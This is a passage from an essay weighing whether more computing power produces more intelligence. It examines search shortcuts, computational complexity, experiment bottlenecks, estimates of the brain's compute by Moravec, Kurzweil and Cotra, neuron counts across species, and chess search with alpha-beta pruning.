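Now suppose the planner has learned from experience to consider only the three most promising options at each step. Looking ten steps ahead then means checking only 59,049 sequences, and the original computer can look 30 steps ahead. The better method adds twenty steps, compared with four from the faster computer. It also makes extra speed more useful, because a millionfold speed-up would now add thirteen steps.

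The shortcut works only if the options it ignores are worse. Finding that out takes knowledge, which can come from better starting assumptions, simplified models of the problem or learned estimates of how promising a situation is. Compute can help produce this knowledge. Genewein and colleagues note that a large enough model, given enough training data, can store solutions once they have been computed, which saves searching for them again. The search argument therefore supports the middle claim for methods that learn such shortcuts, but gives little support to the strong claim.

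The same report lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with more or faster compute:

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking through more steps in the same time, or following more lines of thought at once |
| Working memory and memorization | Keeping far more in mind and memorizing large parts of the internet |
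| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a more powerful or more energy-efficient computer, perhaps while running |
| Exact copying | Backing up, pausing and multiplying a system along with everything it has learned |
| Sharing of experience | Training many copies on what each one has encountered |

In Bostrom's terms, most of these contribute to speed or collective superintelligence. A larger working memory is the most likely to change what a single mind can think, because some ideas may require holding more in mind than a person can. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, running more copies of a model would not make any one of them more intelligent, though an organization of copies might be much more capable than its members.

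### Problems that outgrow faster computers

The benefit of extra speed also depends on how quickly a problem becomes harder as it grows. Suppose one computer can do a trillion steps in the time available, and a new one can do a million times as many. The largest problem each can solve then depends on how many steps a problem of size n requires:

| Steps required | Largest n, old computer | Largest n, new computer |
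|---|---|---|
| n | 1 trillion | 1 million trillion |
| n² | 1 million | 1 billion |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2^n | 39 | 59 |

In the last row, a millionfold speed-up adds only 20 to n, as it does for brute-force versions of AIXI. Known exact methods for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, also take exponential time in the worst case.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, argued that problems like molecular modeling rule out a sudden intelligence explosion. He wrote that computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet modeling molecules is still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the work grows with the square of the system's size, and modeling quantum systems exactly is exponentially difficult.

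Naam thought that designing minds might be similar. He calculated that if it were an n² problem, a machine twice as intelligent as its designers could build only a machine 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of two, since doubling the designer's ability would raise the new machine to only about 1.4 times the original designers' level, or 70% of the level of the machine that built it. This result would contradict the proportionality thesis.

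Gwern objects that the result of Naam's model can't be literally right, because the machine could easily copy itself and so produce one exactly as intelligent. A more charitable reading is that each extra unit of compute adds less intelligence than the one before. Even then, a machine can keep improving by obtaining more compute, which Naam's model held fixed. If intelligence grows with the square root of compute, a millionfold increase in compute multiplies intelligence by a thousand. If each further unit of intelligence requires doubling the compute, the same increase adds only about twenty units.

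Gwern's reply is therefore a good answer to a model with fixed compute, but it doesn't show which curve is correct. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed formalizing such curves so that each side could state which assumptions it thought history had refuted.

Gwern's stronger argument is that results about difficulty usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, while people usually need a good approximate answer to an ordinary case. Programs have found exact solutions to traveling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

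Protein folding, another of Naam's examples, is a similar case. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately using patterns learned from known structures. It doesn't simulate the physics of folding, so it avoids most of the calculation that made the problem look hopeless.

Two agents that face the same steep curve can also differ greatly in performance. Complexity theory ignores constant factors such as hardware speed and the quality of the code, which can make one system thousands of times as fast as another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern also quotes, adds that to surpass people, machines would only need better rough methods for hard problems than people use, not perfect solutions. Muehlhauser (2012) responded in much the same way to the computer scientist Drew McDermott's complexity objection to the intelligence explosion,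 accepting McDermott's view of the mathematics but denying that it made an explosion less plausible.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates that the chess program Komodo, at its 2016 rating, would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Over a five-game match, ignoring draws, its chance of winning would rise to about 99.8%. This is a good reason to expect that a slightly better system could dominate its rivals, but a weaker reason to expect a breakthrough in chemistry, because a chemist has to solve a problem rather than beat an opponent, and one who is slightly better than everyone else may still be far from a solution.

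Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that the hardest mathematics would always leave work for people. Gwern answered that chess and Go are hard in the same formal sense, yet programs had already surpassed the best human players at both. Genewein and colleagues now also cite mathematical results, including an AI-generated proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can become infinite in finite time. The exponential curves still hold, but these examples mean that they are a poor guide to which useful problems a machine will be able to solve.

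### Experiments take time

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 blog post, Kelly argued that many problems can't be solved by thinking alone. The title is his word for the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems such as how to stop aging by reading everything known about them and reasoning very fast. In his view, somebody would still have to run experiments, and cells, animals and patients change at their own pace. Pinker's objection about testing ideas against reality is similar.

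How much this matters depends on how a project divides its time. If a ten-year research program spends eight years on experiments and two on thinking, infinitely fast thinking shortens it to eight years, a speedup of only 1.25 times. If nine of the ten years are thinking, the same change makes the work ten times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Kelly's objection is therefore most serious for fields where experiments take up most of the time, such as research on aging.

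The best reply is that thinking can replace some experiments. Vinge noted that natural selection tests designs only in the world, whereas people can ask "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Machines that run faster and more detailed simulations could extend that advantage, but only if the simulations are accurate enough. Genewein and colleagues include real time among the basic limits on any superintelligence, and they say that weather, living organisms, economies and societies may be too complex to simulate precisely.

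AlphaFold is evidence for both sides. It can predict in minutes or hours a protein structure that might take a laboratory months or years to determine. But its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, and faster processors couldn't have produced that data. Once the data existed, a better method made many further experiments unnecessary.

A faster mind could also run many experiments at once. Minsky imagined a million construction machines building a copy of a machine as complicated as a brain, with a trillion parts. If each made a thousand parts a second, the job would take about seventeen minutes. This works because no part has to be finished before another is started. But a drug trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, however many patients take part. Hanson argued in the debate with Finney and colleagues that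 people have always had far more ideas than they could put into practice, so producing ideas faster might not speed up the economy by much.

### Bodies, culture and tools

Chollet took the objection further in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as much as on a brain. He doubted that a newly created human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. He also argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. As evidence, he pointed out that few people with exceptionally high IQs achieve anything exceptional. If he is right, improving the brain alone soon stops helping, because something else becomes the bottleneck.

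A good way to test this is to keep the surroundings the same and change the brain. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, among human speech and tools, and the animals never learned to hold a conversation. Culture may be necessary for human abilities, but what an animal can do with it depends heavily on its brain. Chollet's evidence about IQ compares people whose brains are very similar, so it is weak evidence about the effects of much larger differences.

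Machines can acquire human culture without a human childhood because they can read so much so quickly. Copies of a system could also pass what they learn directly to one another, whereas people have to put their experience into words for others to interpret. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent machines would eventually develop much faster than human culture.

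Genewein and colleagues also describe machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that this ease of communication could be a disadvantage. People can take in and pass on information only slowly, he argues, so they have to form compact ideas about the world and each other. Machines that exchange huge amounts of data may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem able to use human abstractions, at least to some degree, but don't claim to know whether that is enough.

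Chollet's argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody has written down yet. A machine that has read everything still needs instruments, laboratories and people's cooperation to learn more about the physical world, and making its processor a million times faster does not speed these up by the same factor.

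## Comparing computers with brains

Thought experiments about sped-up minds assume that such a mind already exists. To predict when one might be built, several forecasters have estimated how much computing a human brain does and asked when a computer will do as much. Their estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more. Even a correct estimate would give only the amount of compute, and somebody would still have to write or train a program that used it as well as a brain does.

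### Moravec's estimate from vision

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, started with human vision, which he could compare with computer programs that did similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated what the eye sees as an image of a million points, or pixels. The eye processes about ten images a second. Neurons that carry out one simple operation, such as detecting edges, take up about a thousandth of the depth of the visual cortex, so he supposed that the whole system applies a thousand such operations to each image:

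1,000,000 pixels × 1,000 operations × 10 images per second = 10 billion pixel operations per second

The PDP-10, a mainframe common in AI laboratories at the time, needed at least ten seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, even with carefully hand-written code. A full image of a million pixels is about 16 times as large, so it would take about 160 seconds. To do 10,000 of these full-image operations every second, the machine would have to be about 1.6 million times as fast.

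Moravec then lowered his estimate because a general-purpose computer, unlike the optic nerve, can skip operations that a particular picture doesn't need. He called the reduction an order of magnitude, though he divided by 16, and arrived at 100,000 PDP-10s. Both the reduction and his assumption that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina were guesses. He thought the same job would take 10 to 100 times as many machines in interpreted Lisp, a language popular with AI researchers.

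To compare whole brains with whole computers, Moravec wanted a measure that did not depend on the task. He borrowed one from information theory, which assigns more information to less predictable events. If a machine takes t seconds to move to one of N equally likely next states, its computing power is log₂(N)/t bits per second. A PDP-10 could choose among about 2^27 combinations of instruction and memory location every microsecond, which gives a maximum of 27 million bits per second. Moravec lowered this to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions have the same result. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second. That comes to 40 trillion bits per second, about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

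This measure has little to do with intelligence. A rock scores close to zero, which seems right, but a system scores highest when all its next states are equally likely, so forty billion coins tossed a thousand times a second would match Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec saw part of the problem and wrote that by this standard the amount of computing a device does is "in the mind of the beholder".

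He argued for building faster machines by analogy with flight. Early aircraft struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, but "with enough power anything will fly." Once engineers had some bad airplanes to experiment with, they could improve the wings. He expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would have put human-equivalent hardware on sale for a million dollars by 1986.

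Moravec made two claims. The first was that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that researchers lacked only the machines to run them. This is the middle claim, with the methods of 1976 counted as suitable. The second, which is the weak claim, was that more power would let researchers test rival schemes against each other and use the results to find better ones. The slogan about flying fits the first claim better than the second, which depends on finding better methods.

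### McCarthy's objections

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he called Moravec's statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. But he accepted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase.

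These views are consistent. McCarthy doubted that more hardware would be enough with known methods and denied that it would be necessary with ideal ones. Both views leave open that faster machines would help people find the right methods sooner. He therefore rejected Moravec's version of the middle claim but did not reject the weak claim.

McCarthy also proposed a test. If speed were the only problem, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture, but slowly. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would take about nine hours. McCarthy argued that if brute-force vision worked, somebody should be able to demonstrate it.

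This is the best objection in the exchange because it distinguishes having a slow method from having no method. A faster computer would help a program that takes two days to recognize a chair, but not one that never recognizes it. Moravec could have replied that nobody gets a vision program right on the first attempt, and that a thousand attempts at 44 hours each would take five years. That is a good reason to want faster machines, but he would be conceding that nobody yet knew the solution.

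Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy used to joke that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs from two Newtons and three Einsteins. The computers available to AI researchers in the 1970s did about a million operations a second, so McCarthy's billionfold increase would bring them to about 10^15, roughly what a single data-center AI chip could do by 2022. Today's most capable systems run on such chips, but they use training methods and network designs developed after 1976, so McCarthy's doubts about the ideas of his time look reasonable. His confidence in the computers of the time has much less support, because nobody has come close to human-level intelligence on a machine like the PDP-10.

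### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's best-known estimate came in 1998, in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, publicized along with the paper's abstract. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, again started with the eye:

1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or some movement in one patch of the image.
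2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a full image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

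He predicted that computers this powerful would be cheap in the 2020s and in people's homes before 2030.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume multiplies the retina's computing by a thousand and gives 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his figure. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but a larger neuron need not do more useful computing.

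The estimate also assumes that a program can leave out most of what neurons do. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, and Moravec acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a real one. He meant efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. By contrast, John Stevens wrote in a 1985 magazine article that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second in the life of one retinal nerve cell. His article is quoted in a discussion thread with the same title as Moravec's paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

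If "several" means three, simulating one cell in real time would take 18,000 Crays, and simulating the retina's 10 million or more such cells would take at least 180 billion. Each Cray performs about 100 million operations a second, so the total is more than ten billion times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Both figures could be right, because the larger one is for copying the cells and Moravec's is for copying their results. The results matter more for building a useful machine. But researchers know fairly well what the retina achieves and much less about what most of the brain achieves, so it is hard to say what a program can safely leave out.

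Moravec thought chess supported his figure. Deep Blue calculated chess moves at a rate equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a human brain, and played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of one third would have seemed just as plausible.

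Other writers used different methods. In his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated a higher figure by multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the bits per signal. Kurzweil based his 2005 estimate on scaling up computer models of brain regions. His 2024 estimate was a hundred times lower, mostly because neurons fire less often than he had assumed. In 2020, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared four kinds of estimate for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, but warned that this software might be very hard to create.

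| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Neurons switching a thousand times a second | 4 × 10^13 (bits) | 1986, for $1 million |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 2020s, for about $1,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Moravec's figure, and a count of connections | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004–2008 for the low figure, 2015–2024 for the high one |
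| Kurzweil, 2005 | Models of brain regions, scaled up | 10^16 | About 2020, for $1,000 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Four methods compared | 10^15 probably enough | None |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Connections, with lower firing rates | 10^14 | Human-level AI by 2029 |

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast was fairly accurate. A graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600 can do around 80 trillion operations a second, close to his 100 million MIPS. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast was less accurate, since $1,000 of graphics hardware in 2020 was more than 200 times slower than the 10^16 operations a second he predicted. His 2024 estimate removes most of that shortfall, but only by lowering the speed that hardware needs to match the brain. Even so, in *The Singularity is Nearer* he kept the prediction of human-level AI by 2029 that he had made decades earlier.

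*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list of interview questions prepared with an AI model, refers to Moravec's "vindication" and calls his 1988 forecast of cheap computing remarkably accurate. That is fair for the price of hardware. But a home computer with one of these cards can't do everything a person can, and the best programs it can run have to be trained on much larger computers.

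Moravec had expected something like this. He imagined factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power, which would process the training data and distill the results for smaller machines. He underestimated the difference in power, since a cluster of 100,000 data-center chips has about a million times the power of a good graphics card. Gwern's list of questions includes whether Moravec would now replace the retina estimate with one based on training.

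### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made that change in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her anchors were biological quantities that might indicate how much compute the training would need.

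One anchor was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP. Another was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of life up to the evolution of human brains, perhaps 10^41 FLOP. If a developer's training compute doubled every year, getting from the lifetime figure to the evolution figure would take 56 years, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of anchor.

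Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these two. She assumed that a transformative neural network would use about as much compute per second as a brain, then used results from machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. That estimate depended heavily on how long the network had to act before receiving feedback, which might be a moment for a sentence but months for a business plan. She combined the anchors with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and got a median date of about 2050.

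Yudkowsky attacked the method in 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Similarly, natural selection used a huge amount of computation because it had no foresight, and engineers may find an approach that needs a tiny fraction of it. Until they find it, he thought, they cannot calculate that fraction from any biological number.

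Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were still useful as rough limits. If blind selection produced human intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, intelligent designers who can copy its results will probably not need more. This seems right, but it supports only a very high upper limit on the computation needed. It gives little reason to prefer 2050 to 2030 or 2080, and people wanted the report to help them choose between such dates.

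In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to an earlier date, about 2040, because she now thought that training on short tasks might be enough and that AI able to automate AI research would meet her threshold. Neither reason depended on a new measurement of any brain. She had also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, later estimated that this took about eight months for language models. At that rate, a method becomes about 180 times as efficient over five years, compared with four times if the compute needed halves every two and a half years.

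GPT-4, released in 2023, tested the lifetime anchor more directly. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, 20 times the raw lifetime figure. GPT-4 was impressive, but its impact was not comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had given this anchor only 5% of the weight, so the result isn't a serious failure of her forecast. It does show that training a model with as much computation as a brain performs while growing up does not guarantee that the model will match human abilities.

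### Kurzweil's sum for 2045

Kurzweil's calculation of the date of the singularity is the clearest example of the strong claim. The research group AI Impacts has reconstructed it step by step in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, named after the book of 2005 that contains it. In outline:

1. A human brain does about 10^16 calculations per second. Kurzweil rounds the number of people up to 10^10, so all human brains together do 10^26.
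2. By the early 2030s, people will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, and $1,000 will buy at least 10^17 calculations per second. A year's production will therefore add at least 10^26, as much as all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. A trillion dollars will then buy 10^35, a billion times as much as all human brains.
4. Kurzweil concludes that the intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

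The arithmetic is correct, but the move from the third step to the fourth treats calculations per second as intelligence without further argument. The book's *Epilogue* (2005) does the same for the whole universe, putting its capacity to support intelligence at about 10^90 calculations per second. In a later talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil recalls that in 1999 he used the record of calculations per dollar to predict that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

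The rate of growth is also doubtful. For $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in about 2032 and 10^26 in 2045, computing per dollar would have to double roughly every five months. Even from Kurzweil's most optimistic figure for the early 2030s, 10^20, it would have to double every eight months. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that it doubles every year. At that rate, $1,000 would buy only about 8,000 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2032. Starting from 10^17, a year's production of computers would then have 8,000 times the capacity of all human brains, instead of a billion times. Kurzweil expects the doubling time itself to keep shrinking, and the date of 2045 depends heavily on that expectation.

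AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares all existing brains with the hardware produced in one year, when he should compare them with all existing hardware, although this probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years. More seriously, it says, he never explains why a billionfold advantage marks the singularity. If machines matched all human brains in the early 2030s, the world might change profoundly then.

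Kurzweil himself provides a counterexample to the strong claim. He estimates that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state about 10^42 times per second. He counts these changes as calculations, which gives the rock far more than all human brains combined. Yet he accepts that the rock has essentially no intelligence, because its activity has no useful organization. He writes that enough hardware for a human mind is "necessary but not sufficient", and that the software is even more critical. His considered view is therefore closer to the middle claim, but his calculation for 2045 leaves out the software.

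### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil on software in a 2011 article. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI requires software that can come only from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought science would not advance fast enough to make this possible by 2045.

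Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". In another, quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where millions of years of evolution have shaped every structure for a particular purpose. If they are right, brain scanners could double their resolution every year while understanding grew slowly. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that Kurzweil confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it.

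Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, answered Allen's complexity brake mainly by arguing that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive, and he estimates that it could be compressed to about 50 million. About half of that concerns the brain, so the design takes up some 25 million bytes, less than many ordinary programs. That is too little to list the brain's connections one by one, so the genome must specify patterns that repeat, as in the cerebellum, where the same basic wiring occurs billions of times.

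The argument is effective against the idea that every connection has its own evolved design. But a short design can still be very hard to find, because 25 million bytes is 200 million bits, far too many for a brute-force search. A genome also needs a living cell to read it. The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2010 that a brain develops through interactions among proteins, cells and their surroundings that the DNA sequence doesn't specify. Kurzweil's figure also leaves out experience, which is the source of most of what an adult knows.

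Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it works, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. But engineers would still have to know which details to copy. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and nobody has yet turned it into a simulation that does everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change.

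Language models have since made this dispute less important for AI than it seemed in 2011. Their developers wrote fairly short programs and trained them on enormous amounts of text, without needing a detailed understanding of the brain or a scan of one. This partly supports Kurzweil, because a compact design can acquire a wide range of abilities by learning. But he had used progress in brain science to argue that the software would arrive on time, and that progress turned out to be a poor guide to the timing.

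### Brain size and neuron counts

Brains provide some evidence about whether more hardware brings more intelligence. In 2015, the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues examined brain scans of 13,608 people in Britain. After adjusting for sex, height and other factors, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a test of reasoning.

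These correlations are small but probably real. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. People whose brains are one standard deviation (roughly a tenth) larger than average score about three or four IQ points higher on average. But something else that affects both size and scores, such as childhood nutrition, could explain part of the correlation. At most, the studies suggest that more brain tissue of the same design helps slightly within the human range.

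Comparisons between species cover a much wider range. In 1976, Moravec wrote that every animal close to human intelligence has a nervous system of about a hundred billion neurons. He included elephants and whales among these animals, and thought that people were probably not the most intelligent individuals on the planet. McCarthy replied that people probably were. Neither could reliably check the neuron counts at the time.

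The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel later developed a way to count the neurons in a brain. She dissolves brain tissue into a uniform liquid, counts the cell nuclei in a sample, and works out the total. By this method, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of reasoning and language. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times the human total, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Its cortex has twice the mass of a human one but only 5.6 billion neurons.

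Elephants are a problem for anyone who infers intelligence from total brain size. Moravec's 1998 method, which is based on brain volume, would give an elephant about three times the computing power of a person. A defender could answer that only cortical neurons count, which would put people well ahead of elephants. But in 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex in mammals. That is more than twice as many as a person has. The estimate is open to dispute, because Herculano-Houzel had predicted much lower numbers for large whales and the two groups count cells in different ways. If it is right, the number of cortical neurons doesn't rank animals by general cognitive ability either.

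Birds are exceptions in the other direction. Moravec had noted that crows and ravens often outwit people, and that birds use different brain regions from mammals for difficult kinds of learning. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds pack neurons much more densely than most mammals do. A macaw's brain is about the size of a walnut and a macaque monkey's is about the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain. Brain volume is therefore a poor guide to the number of neurons as well as to intelligence.

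The best biological evidence for the middle claim comes from primates. Herculano-Houzel found that human brains have about as many neurons as expected for primate brains of their size, so in this respect they resemble enlarged versions of other primate brains. People have about twice as many cortical neurons as the great apes and can do far more. But other things also changed as human brains grew, including their wiring, the length of childhood and the amount of culture to learn, so nobody can say how much of the difference in ability comes from the extra neurons.

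### Adding artificial neocortex

Kurzweil's plan for human enhancement depends on his argument that language, art and science became possible because the brains of human ancestors gained more neocortex. He expects that in the 2030s, tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect people's brains to additional neocortex simulated on remote computers. This artificial part could keep growing because it wouldn't have to fit inside a skull. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that by 2045, merging with machines will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold".

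Human brain scans can't support a prediction on that scale. Doubling a brain's volume would put it about ten standard deviations above average, far beyond anyone in the studies. If the trend continued in a straight line, which nobody has reason to assume, the gain would be about 30 to 35 IQ points. Kurzweil could reply that he proposes adding new layers of neocortex, which people with slightly larger brains don't have. The comparison with apes is more relevant to that proposal, but it covers only a doubling of the cortex, in animals that had millions of years to adapt to it.

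The added tissue would also have to work with the existing brain. About 200 million nerve fibers connect the two halves of a human brain, and a child's brain develops with those connections in place. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes. Through so few electrodes, a person could send questions to a powerful computer and receive answers, much as people already do with a phone. The person and computer together might solve far more problems than the person could alone, but most of the thinking would take place in the computer, and its quality would depend on the computer's program.

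## What more compute and better methods bought in chess and other tasks

In his paper comparing brains with computers, Moravec also claimed that how quickly AI programs improve depends on how quickly researchers get faster computers. This claim is easier to check than an estimate of the brain's computing power, because researchers have kept records of what their programs could do and which computers ran them.

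Moravec's main evidence came from the years 1960 to 1990, when AI researchers did not get faster hardware. He reported that general computer power grew 100,000-fold in that time, while the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) explained that laboratories had moved from supercomputers to departmental machines and then to workstations and personal computers, and that each move cut the price without raising the power. After 1990, the power available to a single program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read printed text, take dictation and drive vehicles across the country.

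The timing fits his claim, but data and methods changed too. The speech program Sphinx II, one of his examples, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. In 1992, his own laboratory found tricks that cut the computation needed for a robot's three-dimensional maps a hundredfold. The computers that controlled such robots also became about a hundred times faster, going from about 10 MIPS in the early 1990s to 1,000 in 2000. Better methods therefore helped his own project about as much as a decade of faster hardware. Important methods also appeared during the decades when AI programs ran at 1 MIPS. One was backpropagation, a procedure for training neural networks that became popular in 1986 and is still used.

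Albanie (2025) recently defended the claim in *Reflections on 2025*, which calls Moravec's sentence about pace one of the most consequential in the literature and makes it the basis of a "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie, who now works on testing AI systems, had spent months designing specialized computer vision models before a simple system trained with far more compute beat them in 2021. He expects no plateau, because the hardware due in the next few years will far exceed that of 2025. His experience is a good example of compute beating clever design in one field, but his forecast needs more support, since Moravec described a past tendency and gave no formula for how much improvement a given amount of hardware brings.

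### Looking ahead in chess

A chess program tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. Positions in real games have roughly 35 legal moves on average. If every position had 35, a program using exhaustive search would have to score 35^4 positions, or about 1.5 million, to look four moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. Every further move multiplies the work by 35, so a thousand times the compute lets the program look only about 1.9 moves further ahead.

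Alpha-beta pruning, a method from the early decades of AI, lets the program skip most of this work. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines wins the program's queen. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worse than A, and the program can drop B without looking at the other 34 replies. The program still ends up with a move as good as the one exhaustive search would have found.

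How much work alpha-beta pruning saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If the program always tries the best move first, each extra move of depth multiplies the work by only about 5.9, the square root of 35, which is roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position.

| | Exhaustive search | Ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Positions scored, four moves ahead | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
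| Positions scored, eight moves ahead | 2.25 trillion | 3 million |
| Extra moves from a thousand times the compute | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Real programs come close to this ideal. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) cites an estimate that a chess program must run about six times as fast to search one level deeper.

Pruning makes the program about 600 times as efficient at a depth of four moves and about 750,000 times as efficient at eight. A faster computer can search deeper, which makes pruning more valuable, and pruning doubles the extra depth that a faster computer provides. This makes it hard to say how much of the progress in chess came from hardware and how much from algorithms.

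Deep Blue, often cited as the standard example of brute force, depended on both fast hardware and efficient search methods. According to Moravec, it examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen moves. With 35 possible moves per position, searching every line to that depth would have taken about 650,000 years per move. Ideal pruning would have cut this to about eleven minutes, and other shortcuts, such as remembering positions already examined, reduced the time further.

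A program can also be unable to use extra compute. Alan Turing designed a chess algorithm that looked only two moves ahead, and working out each move by hand took him 15 to 30 minutes. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a calculation that a computer of 2017 would need less than five milliseconds. That is at least 180,000 times as fast, but the algorithm would play the same weak moves unless somebody changed it to look further ahead.

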